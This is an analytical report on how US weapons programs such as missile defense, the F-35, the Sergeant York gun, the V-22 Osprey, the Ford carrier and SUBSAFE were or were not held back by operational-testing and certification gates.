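The Bush administration changed the rules before it set a date. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put the missile defense programs under the new Missile Defense Agency. The Pentagon let the agency, in GAO's words, "effectively defer" the normal acquisition regulations until it handed a system over to a military service. Other major programs must have an approved baseline for cost, schedule and performance, and must ask a senior official outside the program before departing from it, but the agency's director could change its goals without asking. By statute, the director also decided which changes were significant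 enough to report to Congress.

On December 11, 2002, an interceptor missed its target because the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. Six days later Bush announced that the Pentagon would begin fielding missile defenses in 2004. In the White House's *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (2002), he called the first capabilities "modest" and a "starting point". Rumsfeld described them as "very preliminary".

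*Missile Defense Waiver Sought* (Schrader, 2003) reports that the administration then asked Congress to exempt the system from the operational testing law, which would have been a first for a major weapon. Coyle, who had left the Pentagon in 2001, objected publicly, saying, "This is about obeying the law," according to the Acronym Institute.

The Pentagon did not need an exemption, because the operational-testing gate applies only to the decision on full-rate production, and the Missile Defense Agency could field interceptors without ever making that decision. The agency classed the whole system as research and development. In April 2004, GAO's *Missile Defense* recommended independent, realistic operational tests of each version that the agency fielded. The Pentagon refused, replying that no statute required operational tests of developmental items, and that it would run them when a military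 service took over a part of the system and before full-rate production. GAO kept the recommendation, arguing that officials who were already buying and fielding the weapon should have an objective assessment of whether it worked.

The test program shrank as the date approached. At the time of the 2000 review, the Pentagon planned 19 flight tests of the whole system by the end of fiscal 2005, with the last three operational. By the end of 2003, the plan had 12, none operational. Eight of the 12 had already taken place, largely under the conditions that Coyle's office had criticized, and only two more were due before the September 2004 deadline.

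Of the 50 recommendations, the agency was acting on most of those about flight tests, but many of the changes would come too late, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (February 2004), an earlier report with the same main title. For example, the agency was opening five new regions of the Pacific for intercept tests and would use one of them by September 2004. It put off a ground laboratory for testing the kill vehicle in realistic conditions because it needed the money elsewhere. None of the intercept tests planned through 2007 included the simple decoys that had worried Coyle's office most. The first system would depend on Cobra Dane, a radar in Alaska, but the agency had no plan to use it in a flight test before the deadline.

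### What the agency fielded

The agency's own Integrated Management Plan contained eight events, and GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) describes how a program should pass through them. Engineers would assess every critical technology by the first event, finish the design by the second, and by the fourth show in developmental tests that it worked. By the fifth, the agency would assess whether the system was ready for a military service to take over. It could then hand the system over, keep developing it or cancel it.

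The plan also let the agency field a system early, from the third event onward, and do the remaining steps all at once. When Bush gave his order, Ground-based Midcourse Defense was at the third event, and its first parts had just come off a pilot production line. The program then tried to prove the technology, finish the design, build the interceptors and install them within two years.

The agency had interceptors in the ground by the end of September 2004, as scheduled, and kept adding to them. The rest of the first installment, which ran to the end of 2005, fell short of the goals the agency had given Congress in February 2003.

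| | Goal, February 2003 | Result, December 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-based interceptors | Up to 20 | 10 |
| Radars | 4 | 2 |
| Ship-based interceptors | Up to 20 | 9 |
| Ships with missile defense upgrades | 18 | 12 |
| Cost | $6.7 billion | About $7.7 billion, plus work put off until later |
| Performance | Set targets, including a probability of success | Unverified |

Pentagon officials objected that GAO should have used the agency's revised 2005 baseline. GAO answered that goals are no longer valid if managers change them to match their results.

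Most of the extra billion dollars was the cost of maintaining equipment already in the field, which the agency had left out of its first estimate, so the increase is weaker evidence against the deadline than it looks. However, the total excludes work that the agency moved into the next two-year installment, so the real overrun was larger. In fiscal 2005 alone, the main contractor for the ground-based system exceeded its budget by about 25 percent.

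The agency planned nine flight tests of its ground-based and ship-based systems for the year ending September 2005 and completed two successfully. In two of the ground-based tests, the interceptor never left its silo. Investigators traced one of these failures to support arms that did not retract fully, because one part had corroded and others were of an outdated design. Officials in the agency's quality office told GAO that simple checks would have caught both faults.

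Program managers admitted that they had become inattentive to quality control while speeding up the schedule, though they had known for some time that it needed strengthening. When the agency's own auditors examined production of the kill vehicle in 2005, they found that nobody could determine its reliability and that the contractor could not build a consistent product. The managers recommended removing the first nine interceptors from their silos to replace questionable parts.

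All successful intercepts up to that point had used prototype or substitute components. The agency therefore had no data from a complete test of the real system to check its simulations against, and it could not say how well the system would work. After the failures, it restructured the test program to include tests it had skipped in the rush to deliver the system. This cost about $115 million, which the agency took from work that would have made two radars operational.

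### Programs at the same agency with no date

The agency had other weapons in development under the same relaxed rules, and GAO used them as a comparison. The Airborne Laser, a large aircraft with a laser for destroying missiles soon after launch, had no fielding date. Neither did the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a fast rocket for the same purpose. Both programs were following the orderly sequence. The laser team planned to build a prototype, try to shoot down a missile with it no earlier than 2008, and base the design of an operational aircraft on the results.

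This suggests that the date disrupted testing on the ground-based system more than the exemption from the rules did, since all three programs had the exemption. But the comparison is limited because the laser and the rocket were at a much earlier stage, when there was little to produce and so little temptation to start production early.

Programs without a fixed date could also lack discipline and run over budget. The Airborne Laser's contractor overran its budget by $242 million in fiscal 2003. The program manager had intended to keep the laser in a ground laboratory until it reached full power, but in December 2005 the agency's director allowed the team to move it to the aircraft at 83 percent of full power. Officials said this would give 95 percent of the laser's maximum range. The team could take this risk with one aircraft, and it could continue ground tests after the move.

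The Pentagon canceled the Kinetic Energy Interceptor in 2009. The Airborne Laser shot down a test missile in 2010, and the Pentagon closed that program within about two years, after building one aircraft. Neither weapon entered service, but the Pentagon did not have to refit a fleet of them.

GAO found a closer parallel in THAAD, a shorter-range interceptor. Pressure to field it early nearly got it canceled in 1998, and eight of its first nine flight tests revealed problems. The program's manager then switched to a step-by-step approach, and later tests succeeded.

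### Was a partial defense better than none?

Defenders of the 2004 date argued that the country had no protection against a long-range missile, so even a poor defense would be an improvement. They also argued that the agency could not test the system realistically until it had built it. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the agency's director, told senators that earlier tests had given the agency enough confidence to begin realistic, integrated testing (Kadish 2003, *Missile Defense Program and Fiscal Year 2004 Budget*).

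The point about test sites has some merit. Until then, the agency could launch targets only from California and interceptors only from an atoll in the western Pacific, so every intercept followed much the same path. New sites in Alaska would allow more varied tests. But that was a reason to build a test range, which the agency was already doing before Bush's order, not to buy 20 interceptors for operational use.

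The claim that some defense is better than none is harder to dismiss, and GAO did not reject it outright. GAO acknowledged that the agency had fielded equipment sooner than planned. Its main reply was that if the agency kept overlapping development and production to save time, the country might not be able to afford the much larger system the agency still intended to build. GAO also thought the agency could keep fielding the system in stages, as long as each stage depended on test results rather than a date. An editorial in SpaceNews made a similar case, quoting the Welch panel's finding that high technical risk "is not likely to accelerate fielded capability".

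A partial defense is useful only if leaders know how limited it is. In April 2004, Kadish told senators that the agency had "very high odds" of destroying the threats it expected to face, the Arms Control Association (2004) reported. By then, the ground-based system had hit its target in five of eight heavily scripted tests. Even if those tests had been realistic, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 24 to 91 percent.

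Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the odds of hitting it. If each interceptor has a 62.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four hits is 1 − 0.375<sup>4</sup>, or about 98 percent. With the success rate at the bottom of the range, that chance falls to about two in three. Both figures assume that the interceptors fail independently. If all four have the same bad part, they may all fail, and the agency's managers suspected that the first nine interceptors contained unreliable parts. Firing four at a time would also have used eight of the ten interceptors in the ground on two warheads.

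The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) went further and argued that the system would have no demonstrated capability and would fail against a real attack. The tests left open whether it would work in a real attack, and a president in a crisis might have relied on "very high odds" that nobody had measured.

### The later record

Retrofitting the first interceptors took years, and SpaceNews reported in 2012 that the "extensive and expensive" work was still going on. By then the agency had also halted production of a newer version because it, too, needed a retrofit. According to GAO findings that SpaceNews cited, the cost of confirming that the newer version worked had risen from $236 million to $1 billion, and the problem had added several years to its schedule.

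The system missed its target in three consecutive intercept tests, two in 2010 and one in 2013, then hit its target in 2014. It first hit a target of intercontinental range in May 2017, more than 12 years after the agency installed the first interceptors. It also succeeded in tests in 2019 and 2023.

The agency kept expanding the system while these results came in, and by the end of 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. In 2019 the Pentagon canceled a redesigned kill vehicle that was supposed to be more reliable. In 2024 it chose Lockheed Martin to build a replacement interceptor, with the first due in 2028. As of 2026, Ground-based Midcourse Defense is still the country's main protection against long-range missiles, and it is part of the plans for Golden Dome, the larger missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025.

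## How did the F-35 enter service before its tests were finished?

The Missile Defense Agency avoided the operational-testing gate by never asking to start full-rate production. The F-35 program did ask, in March 2024, after completing the tests the law required. By then it had delivered close to 1,000 fighters, and the Marine Corps had declared its version operational almost nine years earlier.

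The F-35 is a single-seat stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions. The Air Force's F-35A uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps' F-35B can take off from a short deck and land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470, and 19 foreign customers are also buying the jet.

### How many jets count as "low-rate"?

The law only stops a program from going beyond low-rate production, so its effect depends on how many aircraft the Pentagon can build at the low rate. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, section 4231, the official who makes the Milestone B decision also sets the low-rate quantity, which should be no more than the "minimum quantity necessary". The same official can approve an increase later. If the quantity exceeds 10 percent of the planned total, the secretary of defense must give Congress the reasons in a regular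 status report. The section sets no upper limit and does not define what counts as an acceptable reason.

In October 2001, before Lockheed had built any F-35s, the Pentagon approved low-rate production of 465 of them, according to the Department of Defense's status report *F-35 SAR* (2023). That was about 19 percent of the 2,456 production aircraft in the current US plan, well past the 10 percent mark.

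### The case for building early

The Pentagon overlapped production with testing because officials believed that design tools, simulations and computer models had become good enough to find most problems before flight tests did. If so, flight tests would mainly confirm the design, and delaying production until they were finished would waste time and money.

Flight tests soon contradicted this. In a 2011 interview reprinted in the Congressional Record (2011), David Venlet, the admiral who ran the program, said people had expected the F-35 to produce fewer surprises than earlier fighters, but "It's more like standard fighters." The Pentagon had already cut its planned order for fiscal 2011 from 42 jets to 30, and Venlet wanted production to slow further. Even so, DOT&E calculated that the program had done only about 34 percent of its planned flight testing by November 2012, when it was starting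 the fifth of 11 initial production batches.

In February 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, said that putting the jet into production "years before the first test flight was acquisition malpractice" (Breaking Defense, 2012). His timeline was inexact, since production and test flights both began in 2006, but his criticism of the original reasoning was sound. He said the Pentagon had relied on "optimistic predictions" about its models and was now "paying the price" (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

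Fixing the problems that flight tests had revealed would probably cost more than $1.7 billion, mainly because the Pentagon had started building jets too early, according to a 2013 draft GAO report described by International Business Times. That is about a third of one percent of the $536 billion that the Pentagon now expects to spend on developing and buying the F-35, though the comparison ignores inflation and the estimate dates from before the Pentagon had bought most of its jets. Even so, retrofit bills alone do not make a strong case against concurrency. The more serious problem was that for years the services owned jets that could do only part of their job.

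### Three declarations

Each of the three services decided for itself when its F-35s had reached initial operational capability (IOC), and none waited for the formal operational test to finish. BNN Bloomberg (2024) lists the year of each decision.

| Service | IOC declared | Software | Formal operational testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marine Corps | July 2015 | Block 2B, an early version with limited combat functions | A planned evaluation of Block 2B had been dropped in 2014 |
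| Air Force | 2016 | Block 3i, much the same functions on newer computers | Not yet started |
| Navy | 2019 | Block 3F, the full version in the original plan | Under way, and more than four years from completion |

The Marine Corps was the first to put the F-35 into service, and it did so with the least evidence. The program had planned a proper evaluation of Block 2B, but by early 2014 it clearly would not be ready in time. Instead, the Marine Corps put six F-35Bs aboard the USS Wasp, an amphibious assault ship, for 12 days in May 2015, an exercise it called "Operational Test One".

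DOT&E sent analysts to watch the demonstration on USS Wasp. In a memo of July 22, about a week before the Marine Corps declared IOC, it disputed calling the event an operational test. According to DOT&E's *Observations on the Marine Corps F-35B Demonstration on USS Wasp* (2015), the event was not an operational test "in either a formal or an informal sense" and could not show that the jet was ready for even limited combat. The jets carried no weapons and lacked parts of the sensor system that warns pilots of incoming missiles. Crews often ignored faults in combat electronics as long as the aircraft could fly safely. A real deployment would have put more than 20 other aircraft on the same deck. Contractors helped with repairs that marines could not yet do alone, and other aircraft fetched spare parts from shore.

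Even with this help, the Marines struggled to keep more than two or three of the six jets flyable on any given day. On May 21 they flew one of their six scheduled hours. Weather caused some of the shortfall, because the F-35 was not allowed within 25 nautical miles of lightning. But by evening four of the six jets were out of action and a fifth was only partly working.

Lieutenant General Jon Davis, the head of Marine aviation, called the exercise "highly successful". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his figures of 108 sorties, 85.5 flying hours, ten pilots qualified to operate from the ship, and 91 marines trained in maintenance and related work. The sortie count is somewhat inflated because the Marines counted every takeoff and landing. DOT&E noted that this method would count one pilot's flight of about an hour and a half on May 26 as six sorties.

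DOT&E agreed that the training was useful, and that it was better to find maintenance problems on the Wasp than on a first deployment. It and the Marine Corps differed mostly over what the exercise proved. Learning to land, refuel and repair a jet at sea is real progress, but it doesn't show whether the jet can survive a fight. The Marine Corps declared initial operational capability even though DOT&E warned in *F-35 JSF*, its annual assessment for fiscal 2015, that a Block 2B jet in combat would need outside help to avoid threats and find targets.

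### A late simulator and a rising limit

The Pentagon had hoped to approve full-rate production of the F-35 in 2019. Besides flying over test ranges, crews had to complete 64 scored combat scenarios in the Joint Simulation Environment, a Maryland facility where pilots fly simulated F-35s against threats that are hard to reproduce on a range. Defense One (2024) reported that technical problems with the simulator and the COVID-19 pandemic delayed those runs until September 2023. DOT&E delivered its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, approved full-rate production the next month.

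Production went ahead before the simulator was ready. In April 2021 the Pentagon raised the approved low-rate quantity from 465 to 968 aircraft, or 39 percent of the planned US purchase. In the 2023 status report, it explained that it needed to prevent a break in production and build up to full-rate production, then planned for December 2023. This reason fits the statutory purpose of an "orderly increase" in the production rate. It also means a late test can justify a larger low-rate quantity, because a program that waits longer for its full-rate decision needs more aircraft to keep the production line busy.

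GAO objected repeatedly. In 2020 the Pentagon did not concur with GAO's recommendation to evaluate production risks, though GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* acknowledged that other steps the Pentagon had in mind would serve the same purpose. Two years later GAO warned that the program risked more retrofits by buying up to 152 aircraft a year before testing ended, according to Defense One (2022). This was still classed as low-rate production, though 152 aircraft is more than the entire B-1B fleet. FLYING's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says* quoted GAO's estimate that the Pentagon would buy a third of all its F-35s before deciding whether the jet was ready for full-rate production.

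The program had delivered more than 1,000 jets to the United States and its partners by October 2024. It delivered only a few dozen of those after the March decision, so the total in March was probably a little under 1,000.

None of this broke the operational-testing law. At Milestone B an official set a low-rate quantity above 10 percent, which the law allows. When the tests ran late, the Pentagon raised the quantity and gave Congress a reason. The services put the jets to use under their own definitions of IOC. After the simulator runs ended, DOT&E submitted its report, and the acquisition chief then approved full-rate production, as section 4171 requires.

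The F-35 shows that a gate on one production stage constrains little if there is no effective limit on the stage before it. If the Pentagon had limited low-rate production to a tenth of its planned purchase, about 246 jets, the full-rate decision would have controlled the other 90 percent. With 968 approved, it controlled 61 percent. Even 61 percent overstates its control, because if LaPlante had refused in March 2024, the Pentagon could have raised the low-rate quantity again and kept building. The program's managers therefore had much less to lose from a late simulator than if production had been about to stop.

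Congress also had little leverage over the full-rate production decision. According to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, congressional staff seem to have had limited access to the classified test report and very little time to read it. The law gives Congress no specific way to object to such a decision, so it would have had to cut funding for the jets to stop it.

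A hard ceiling would have had drawbacks. The Pentagon reasonably worried about a break in production, because suppliers lose skilled workers when a line stops and restarting it is expensive. But Congress could cap the number of jets built per year until testing ends, which would keep the line open while limiting how many need fixing. The Pentagon did something like this voluntarily when it cut the 2011 order.

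### What the early jets were good for

Four years after his "malpractice" remark, Kendall and Christopher Bogdan, the general then running the program, told the Senate that the program was "executing well" and that the F-35 had passed 50,000 flight hours (Kendall and Bogdan, 2016). Those hours gave thousands of pilots and mechanics practice they couldn't get from manuals, while engineers finished the software.

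Early production also gave commanders more jets to use in war. US F-35s have flown heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026). The Pentagon would have had far fewer to send if it had built only test aircraft until 2024.

This is a good argument for building some jets early, but a weaker one for building 968 before the full-rate decision. Training squadrons need only part of that number, and a large fleet helps only if the jets work. Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025, the share of time that an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 to 44 percent, according to GAO (2026). Testing delays are only part of the cause, since the services have also been short of spare parts. But a slower build-up would have left more money for parts and repairs.

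### The upgrade that arrived untested

The tests behind the March 2024 decision covered jets with Block 3F software. New jets by then had different computers, memory and cockpit displays, an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). It is meant to support Block 4, a long list of new combat functions. The software did not run properly on the new hardware, so from July 2023 the services refused delivery and Lockheed parked the finished jets. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* notes that the Pentagon approved full-rate production while the services were still refusing delivery.

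After refusing the jets for a year, the services agreed in July 2024 to take them with a cut-down version of the software, in which engineers had switched off combat functions that older F-35s already had. Pilots could train in these jets but not fly them in combat. That spring, the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024), which manages the program, had told a House subcommittee that overlapping development with production was Block 4's "most critical challenge". The Pentagon had been criticizing the same practice on the original jet since 2011.

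By the end of September 2025 the program had delivered 158 TR-3 jets, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. None of the jets delivered to the US services was capable of combat, and testers had not completed any dedicated operational test of the TR-3 upgrade. One software release for the older jets needed at least 13 versions instead of the planned three. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on that release in fiscal 2025, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier releases.

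The full-rate gate did not stop any of this, because the program had already passed it. The Pentagon made Block 4 a separate subprogram when it approved full-rate production, and DOT&E still approves the test plans, but Lockheed can deliver jets before the tests are finished. As of August 2026 the Pentagon had not certified TR-3 for combat, and the jets delivered over the previous two years were confined to training. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Lockheed had delivered six new F-35Bs to the Marine Corps without radars because the new radar was late.

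## Which gates stopped a program that had a schedule to keep?

Some programs have had to stop for a test despite their schedules. In 1985 the Army lost an antiaircraft gun that was already in production. The Marine Corps got a new transport aircraft about six years later than it had hoped, and the Navy had to set off explosives beside its newest carrier after trying for years to defer that trial to the next ship. The Navy also refuses to certify a submarine until inspectors have seen proof that its hull and fittings are sound. The rules behind these decisions were not much stricter than the ones the F-35 program easily satisfied, and the submarine rule isn't a statute, so the wording of the rules can't fully explain why they held programs back.

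### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York to travel with its tanks and shoot down attack aircraft and helicopters. It mounted two radar-directed 40-millimeter guns on an old tank chassis and planned to buy 614 of the vehicles for about $4 billion. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army started the program in February 1977 and expected to reach initial operational capability in October 1983, after about six and a half years. Seven other large Army weapons had taken nearly 12 years on average.

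To save time, the Army ran a 29-month contest between two contractors, supervised them as little as possible, and put off much of the testing until after production had begun. In May 1981 it chose Ford Aerospace. The contract let the Army buy three batches of guns at fixed prices, a year apart, starting in May 1982. The Army tied each purchase to a calendar date rather than a test result. The fixed prices controlled costs, but they also made any delay look expensive. When GAO urged caution, the Pentagon replied that keeping to the schedule would save money, and the Army bought the first two batches, a total of 146 guns.

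Early tests went badly, and Congress heard little about it. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles in a durability test, but fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles because time ran short and the gun kept breaking down. In its data sheet for Congress, the Pentagon reported only that the Army had done less than planned.

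In early 1984 a Pentagon undersecretary told the Army not to buy the third batch of DIVAD guns until it had solid test results. The Army responded with a five-day trial that July. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile account, reports that testers attached radar amplifiers to a drone helicopter, first one and then four, until the gun could find it. Army officers said the amplifiers made the drone look like a larger Soviet helicopter. GAO called the results inconclusive. In September Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed further production until the Army had run a realistic test, and the new tests cost $54 million, Time reported.

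The 1983 act that created DOT&E barred a decision on full production until the director had reported, but the Pentagon noted that it had approved the Sergeant York before the act passed. Congress therefore wrote a condition for this one weapon. The *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1985* (U.S. Congress, 1984) barred the Army from spending that year's money on a production contract until it had finished initial production testing, the secretary had reported the results to Congress, and 30 days had passed.

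The Sergeant York gun might have passed a test against its contract alone. It met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, although its power system ran for only 36 hours between failures and the contract required 260. The operational test, from April to June 1985, was harder. The Army staged 30-minute mock battles, 51 of them valid, and compared losses among troops defended by the Sergeant York with losses among troops defended by the older Vulcan gun. The Sergeant York would pass if it cut losses to air attack by 27 to 36 percent.

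The Army evaluated the results three times, each more favorably than the last. Evaluators at its experimentation center, who gave most weight to more than 1,200 separate chances to engage an aircraft, found the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency left out some battles in which the aircraft had posed no threat and concluded that the gun met the criteria, but acknowledged that the criteria had limits. The office of the Army secretary then called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention those limits. The Pentagon told GAO, perhaps correctly, that the later evaluations used fuller data.

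DOT&E, then less than two years old, reviewed the same data and found that the Sergeant York had not adequately protected the troops and spent too much time under repair. Even by the Army's count, the gun was available at most 64 percent of the time, when the requirement was 90 percent. Weinberger accepted DOT&E's evaluation and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns.

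Weinberger put the total cost at $1.8 billion. *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that Army officials had told him five days earlier that they could finish 263 guns for about $200 million more, close to the expected cost of settling with the contractors. On those figures, cancellation saved almost nothing on the guns already under contract. But it avoided the cost of buying the other 350 or so, and of crewing, supplying and repairing a weapon that had failed to protect troops in the Army's own tests. The Army still had no good replacement for the Vulcan.

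The rushed schedule hadn't saved much time either. By 1985 the Army expected the Sergeant York to reach initial operational capability in March 1987, ten years after the program started. The Army had used a similar strategy for the Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in just over six years. GAO noted that the rocket launcher was much simpler, with no radar and no moving targets to hit. But the Army had also left time for an operational test of production launchers before it approved full production, and the original Sergeant York plan had no such test before that decision.

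### The V-22 Osprey

The Osprey's rotors tilt, so it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an airplane. The Marine Corps planned to buy 360 to replace helicopters that had been in service since the 1960s. Developmental flight testing began in February 1997 and fell behind schedule immediately, and the program restructured its test plan several times to stay within its budget and schedule.

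One of the cuts affected tests of a known danger called vortex ring state, in which a helicopter descending too fast at low forward speed sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. The Osprey has a rotor on each wingtip, and if only one loses lift, the aircraft can tip over. The Navy, which managed the program, had planned to investigate this and related handling problems under 103 test conditions. It cut the number to 49 and flew 33, GAO found. The 16 of those 49 that it skipped were at high weights and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots.

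In April 2000 an Osprey in operational testing entered vortex ring state while landing in Arizona, and the crash killed all 19 marines aboard. The skipped tests would have shown where the danger began, though they might not have saved the marines, since the flight manual already limited how fast a pilot could descend at low speed. The Navy's investigators were still concerned at how easily a pilot could lose control.

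The operational test continued until July. The program had asked for 21 waivers beforehand, so testers did not try the aircraft in icing conditions or in air combat maneuvers. The Navy had also reduced the number of critical questions about the aircraft's effectiveness from seven to four, and had raised the permitted distance for a short takeoff on land from 500 feet to 3,000.

*MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable*, an October 2000 article by Navy public affairs writer Dady, reported that the Navy's own testers had found the Osprey effective and, at least for operations from land, suitable. DOT&E, under Philip Coyle, used the same test results and reported in November that the aircraft was effective but not suitable, because it broke down too often and needed too much maintenance. During the test, it had been able to perform a mission only 57 percent of the time.

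In the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Regular Briefing* (2000), Marine general James Amos said that nine Ospreys at the training squadron in North Carolina had reached 73 percent in the first 13 days of November. A few months later, the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating allegations that senior officers had pressed marines in that squadron to falsify maintenance records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey*. The allegations don't prove the 73 percent figure was wrong, but they show how weak a gate can be if its evidence comes from people who need the program to pass.

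The operational-testing law required a DOT&E report but did not require it to be favorable, so the Navy could legally have gone ahead with full-rate production. Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, told the same press conference that the report found the aircraft ready for production. On December 5 the Navy's acquisition chief asked for more data and moved the decision to later that month. Six days later another Osprey crashed, killing its crew of four. The journalist Ramon Lopez reported that a hydraulic failure had combined with a software fault. Aviation Week's *Navy Delays V-22 Production Decision in Wake of Latest Fatal Osprey Crash* reported that the Navy had been "on the verge" of approving full-rate production. After the crash, the Navy grounded the fleet and put off the decision.

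Defense Secretary William Cohen appointed outside experts to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program. In 2001 the panel found that the Osprey met all 13 of its key performance requirements and that the tiltrotor concept was not fundamentally flawed, but that the aircraft was too unreliable for operational use. It recommended that the Pentagon keep the program, cut production to the minimum needed to keep the factory running, and spend the savings on fixing the design. It also wanted a flight-readiness review before each phase of the return to service, so that the program would advance when it met certain conditions rather than on a set date.

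The Osprey flew again in May 2002, and each new block of testing began only after the one before it, as DOT&E described. Testers returned to high rates of descent and to tests the program had earlier waived. DOT&E submitted a second report in 2005, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that year. The Marine Corps, which had once hoped to field its first squadron in 2001, declared IOC in June 2007 and sent ten Ospreys to Iraq in September.

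The V-22's gate held only after 23 deaths, and it delayed the Marine Corps by about six years, but it limited how many faulty aircraft the Pentagon bought in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft Program*, the Pentagon bought between 9 and 11 a year from fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2006, then 16 in 2007 and 36 in 2009. The 62 aircraft bought in the first six years kept the factory open, and they were fewer than half the number of F-35s the Pentagon was prepared to buy in a single year before that program's own production decision.

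### The shock trial of the Gerald R. Ford

In a shock trial, the Navy sets off explosives underwater near a crewed ship to find out whether its equipment keeps working. The USS Gerald R. Ford was the first of a new class of aircraft carriers, with new catapults, gear for stopping landing aircraft, and radar. Its delivery date had slipped from September 2015 to March 2016 and would slip again to 2017. The Navy was down to ten carriers and wanted the Ford at sea.

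A shock trial on the Ford could delay its deployment by up to six months, so the Navy proposed to hold the trial on the second ship, the John F. Kennedy, perhaps as late as 2025. The Navy argued that it was testing the Ford's components separately, had designed them to resist shock, and would use computer models to cover the rest, according to VesselFinder's *US Costliest Carrier to be shock tested, Pentagon officials order*.

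The live-fire law gave DOT&E a role in testing how well the ship would survive an attack, but the promise to hold this trial on this ship came from a test plan approved in 2007. The Navy needed DOT&E's approval to change that plan. DOT&E withdrew its approval of the Navy's live-fire plan in June 2012. It sent back a revision in 2014 because the revision moved the trial to the Kennedy, and it rejected the ship's overall test plan for the same reason in February 2015.

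These refusals left the Navy without an approved plan, but DOT&E couldn't order the Navy to set off explosives, so someone above both had to settle the dispute. Officials wrote in a memo to Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, that a delay was "not acceptable because the risks are not acceptable," gCaptain reported. In August 2015, the deputy secretary of defense sided with DOT&E and ordered the Navy to hold the trial before the Ford's first deployment, DOT&E reported.

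In 2018, under a new administration, the Navy again proposed using the Kennedy, claiming this would save at least a year, and left the decision to Defense Secretary James Mattis, The Diplomat (2018) reported. The order to test the Ford stood. In 2021 the Navy set off three 40,000-pound charges over four months, each closer to the Ford than the last, according to Inside Defense's *Ford wraps full ship shock trials*.

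The Navy announced that the ship had withstood the blasts. According to Shephard Media's *Ford-class carriers still struggle to hit design targets, says DOT&E*, DOT&E's annual report added that the trial had revealed several design shortfalls that had not shown up in computer models or component tests. The Navy had cited those models and tests as a reason to delay the trial. The number and severity of the shortfalls are not public, so the trial's full value is hard to judge.

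The trial caused little delay. In 2018 the Navy planned to deploy the Ford in 2022, and it did so. The gate held without a fatal accident to prompt it. But the trial came late. The Navy had already launched the Kennedy by 2021, so any design fault the two ships shared would need a repair on both. The deputy secretary had required the trial before the Ford's deployment, but had not made the Kennedy's construction wait for it.

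### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with all 129 people aboard. The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, the same year. SUBSAFE certifies only what keeps seawater out of a submarine and what lets it return to the surface if water gets in, not its sonar, torpedoes or speed. This narrow scope makes the rules easier to defend, because nobody can trade a sound hull for better performance elsewhere.

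The Navy wanted its submarines at sea during the Cold War, but the extra inspections and repairs kept them in the shipyards longer, which put pressure on the schedule.

SUBSAFE depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a record of a measurement or test that someone else can check. For a single pipe joint, that could include the composition of the metal, the welder's qualification and the inspection result. According to Thresher Base, a memorial group, the Navy keeps these records for the submarine's whole life. An experienced engineer's assurance that the joint is fine does not replace a missing record.

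Three groups share the decision. The program manager controls the budget and schedule, engineers outside the program office decide whether a boat may depart from a technical requirement, and a safety and quality office checks the evidence. The manager can ask for an exception but can't grant one. Auditors inspect each boat before certification and return to inspect the shipyards. NASA sent a team in 2002 to study this arrangement for human spaceflight, and the team planned to watch a certification audit, according to NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002).

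No act of Congress created SUBSAFE, but this non-statutory gate has lasted more than 60 years.

SUBSAFE had a large gap in its early years because the Navy let uncertified submarines keep sailing, at restricted depths, until it could fit the certification work into their overhauls. The Navy had deferred this work on the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress, in testimony published by SpaceRef, that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The Navy has an interest in that answer, and experts still dispute why the Scorpion sank. Its loss is therefore not firm evidence for or against the value of certification, but it does show that the Navy, when short of time, allowed an uncertified boat to go to sea.

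In the 48 years before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years, and in the next 50 years it lost no certified boat, by Thresher Base's count. The comparison favors SUBSAFE because the earlier period begins in 1915, when submarines were primitive, and includes two world wars. Suppose better engineering and training alone would have cut the rate to one loss every ten years. If losses occurred independently at that rate, the chance of none in 50 years would be *e*<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7 percent. If the Scorpion counts as a failure of the program, the chance of one loss or none would be 6*e*<sup>−5</sup>, about 4 percent. So a threefold gain from other causes probably would not explain the full improvement, but this calculation does not show that SUBSAFE produced it.

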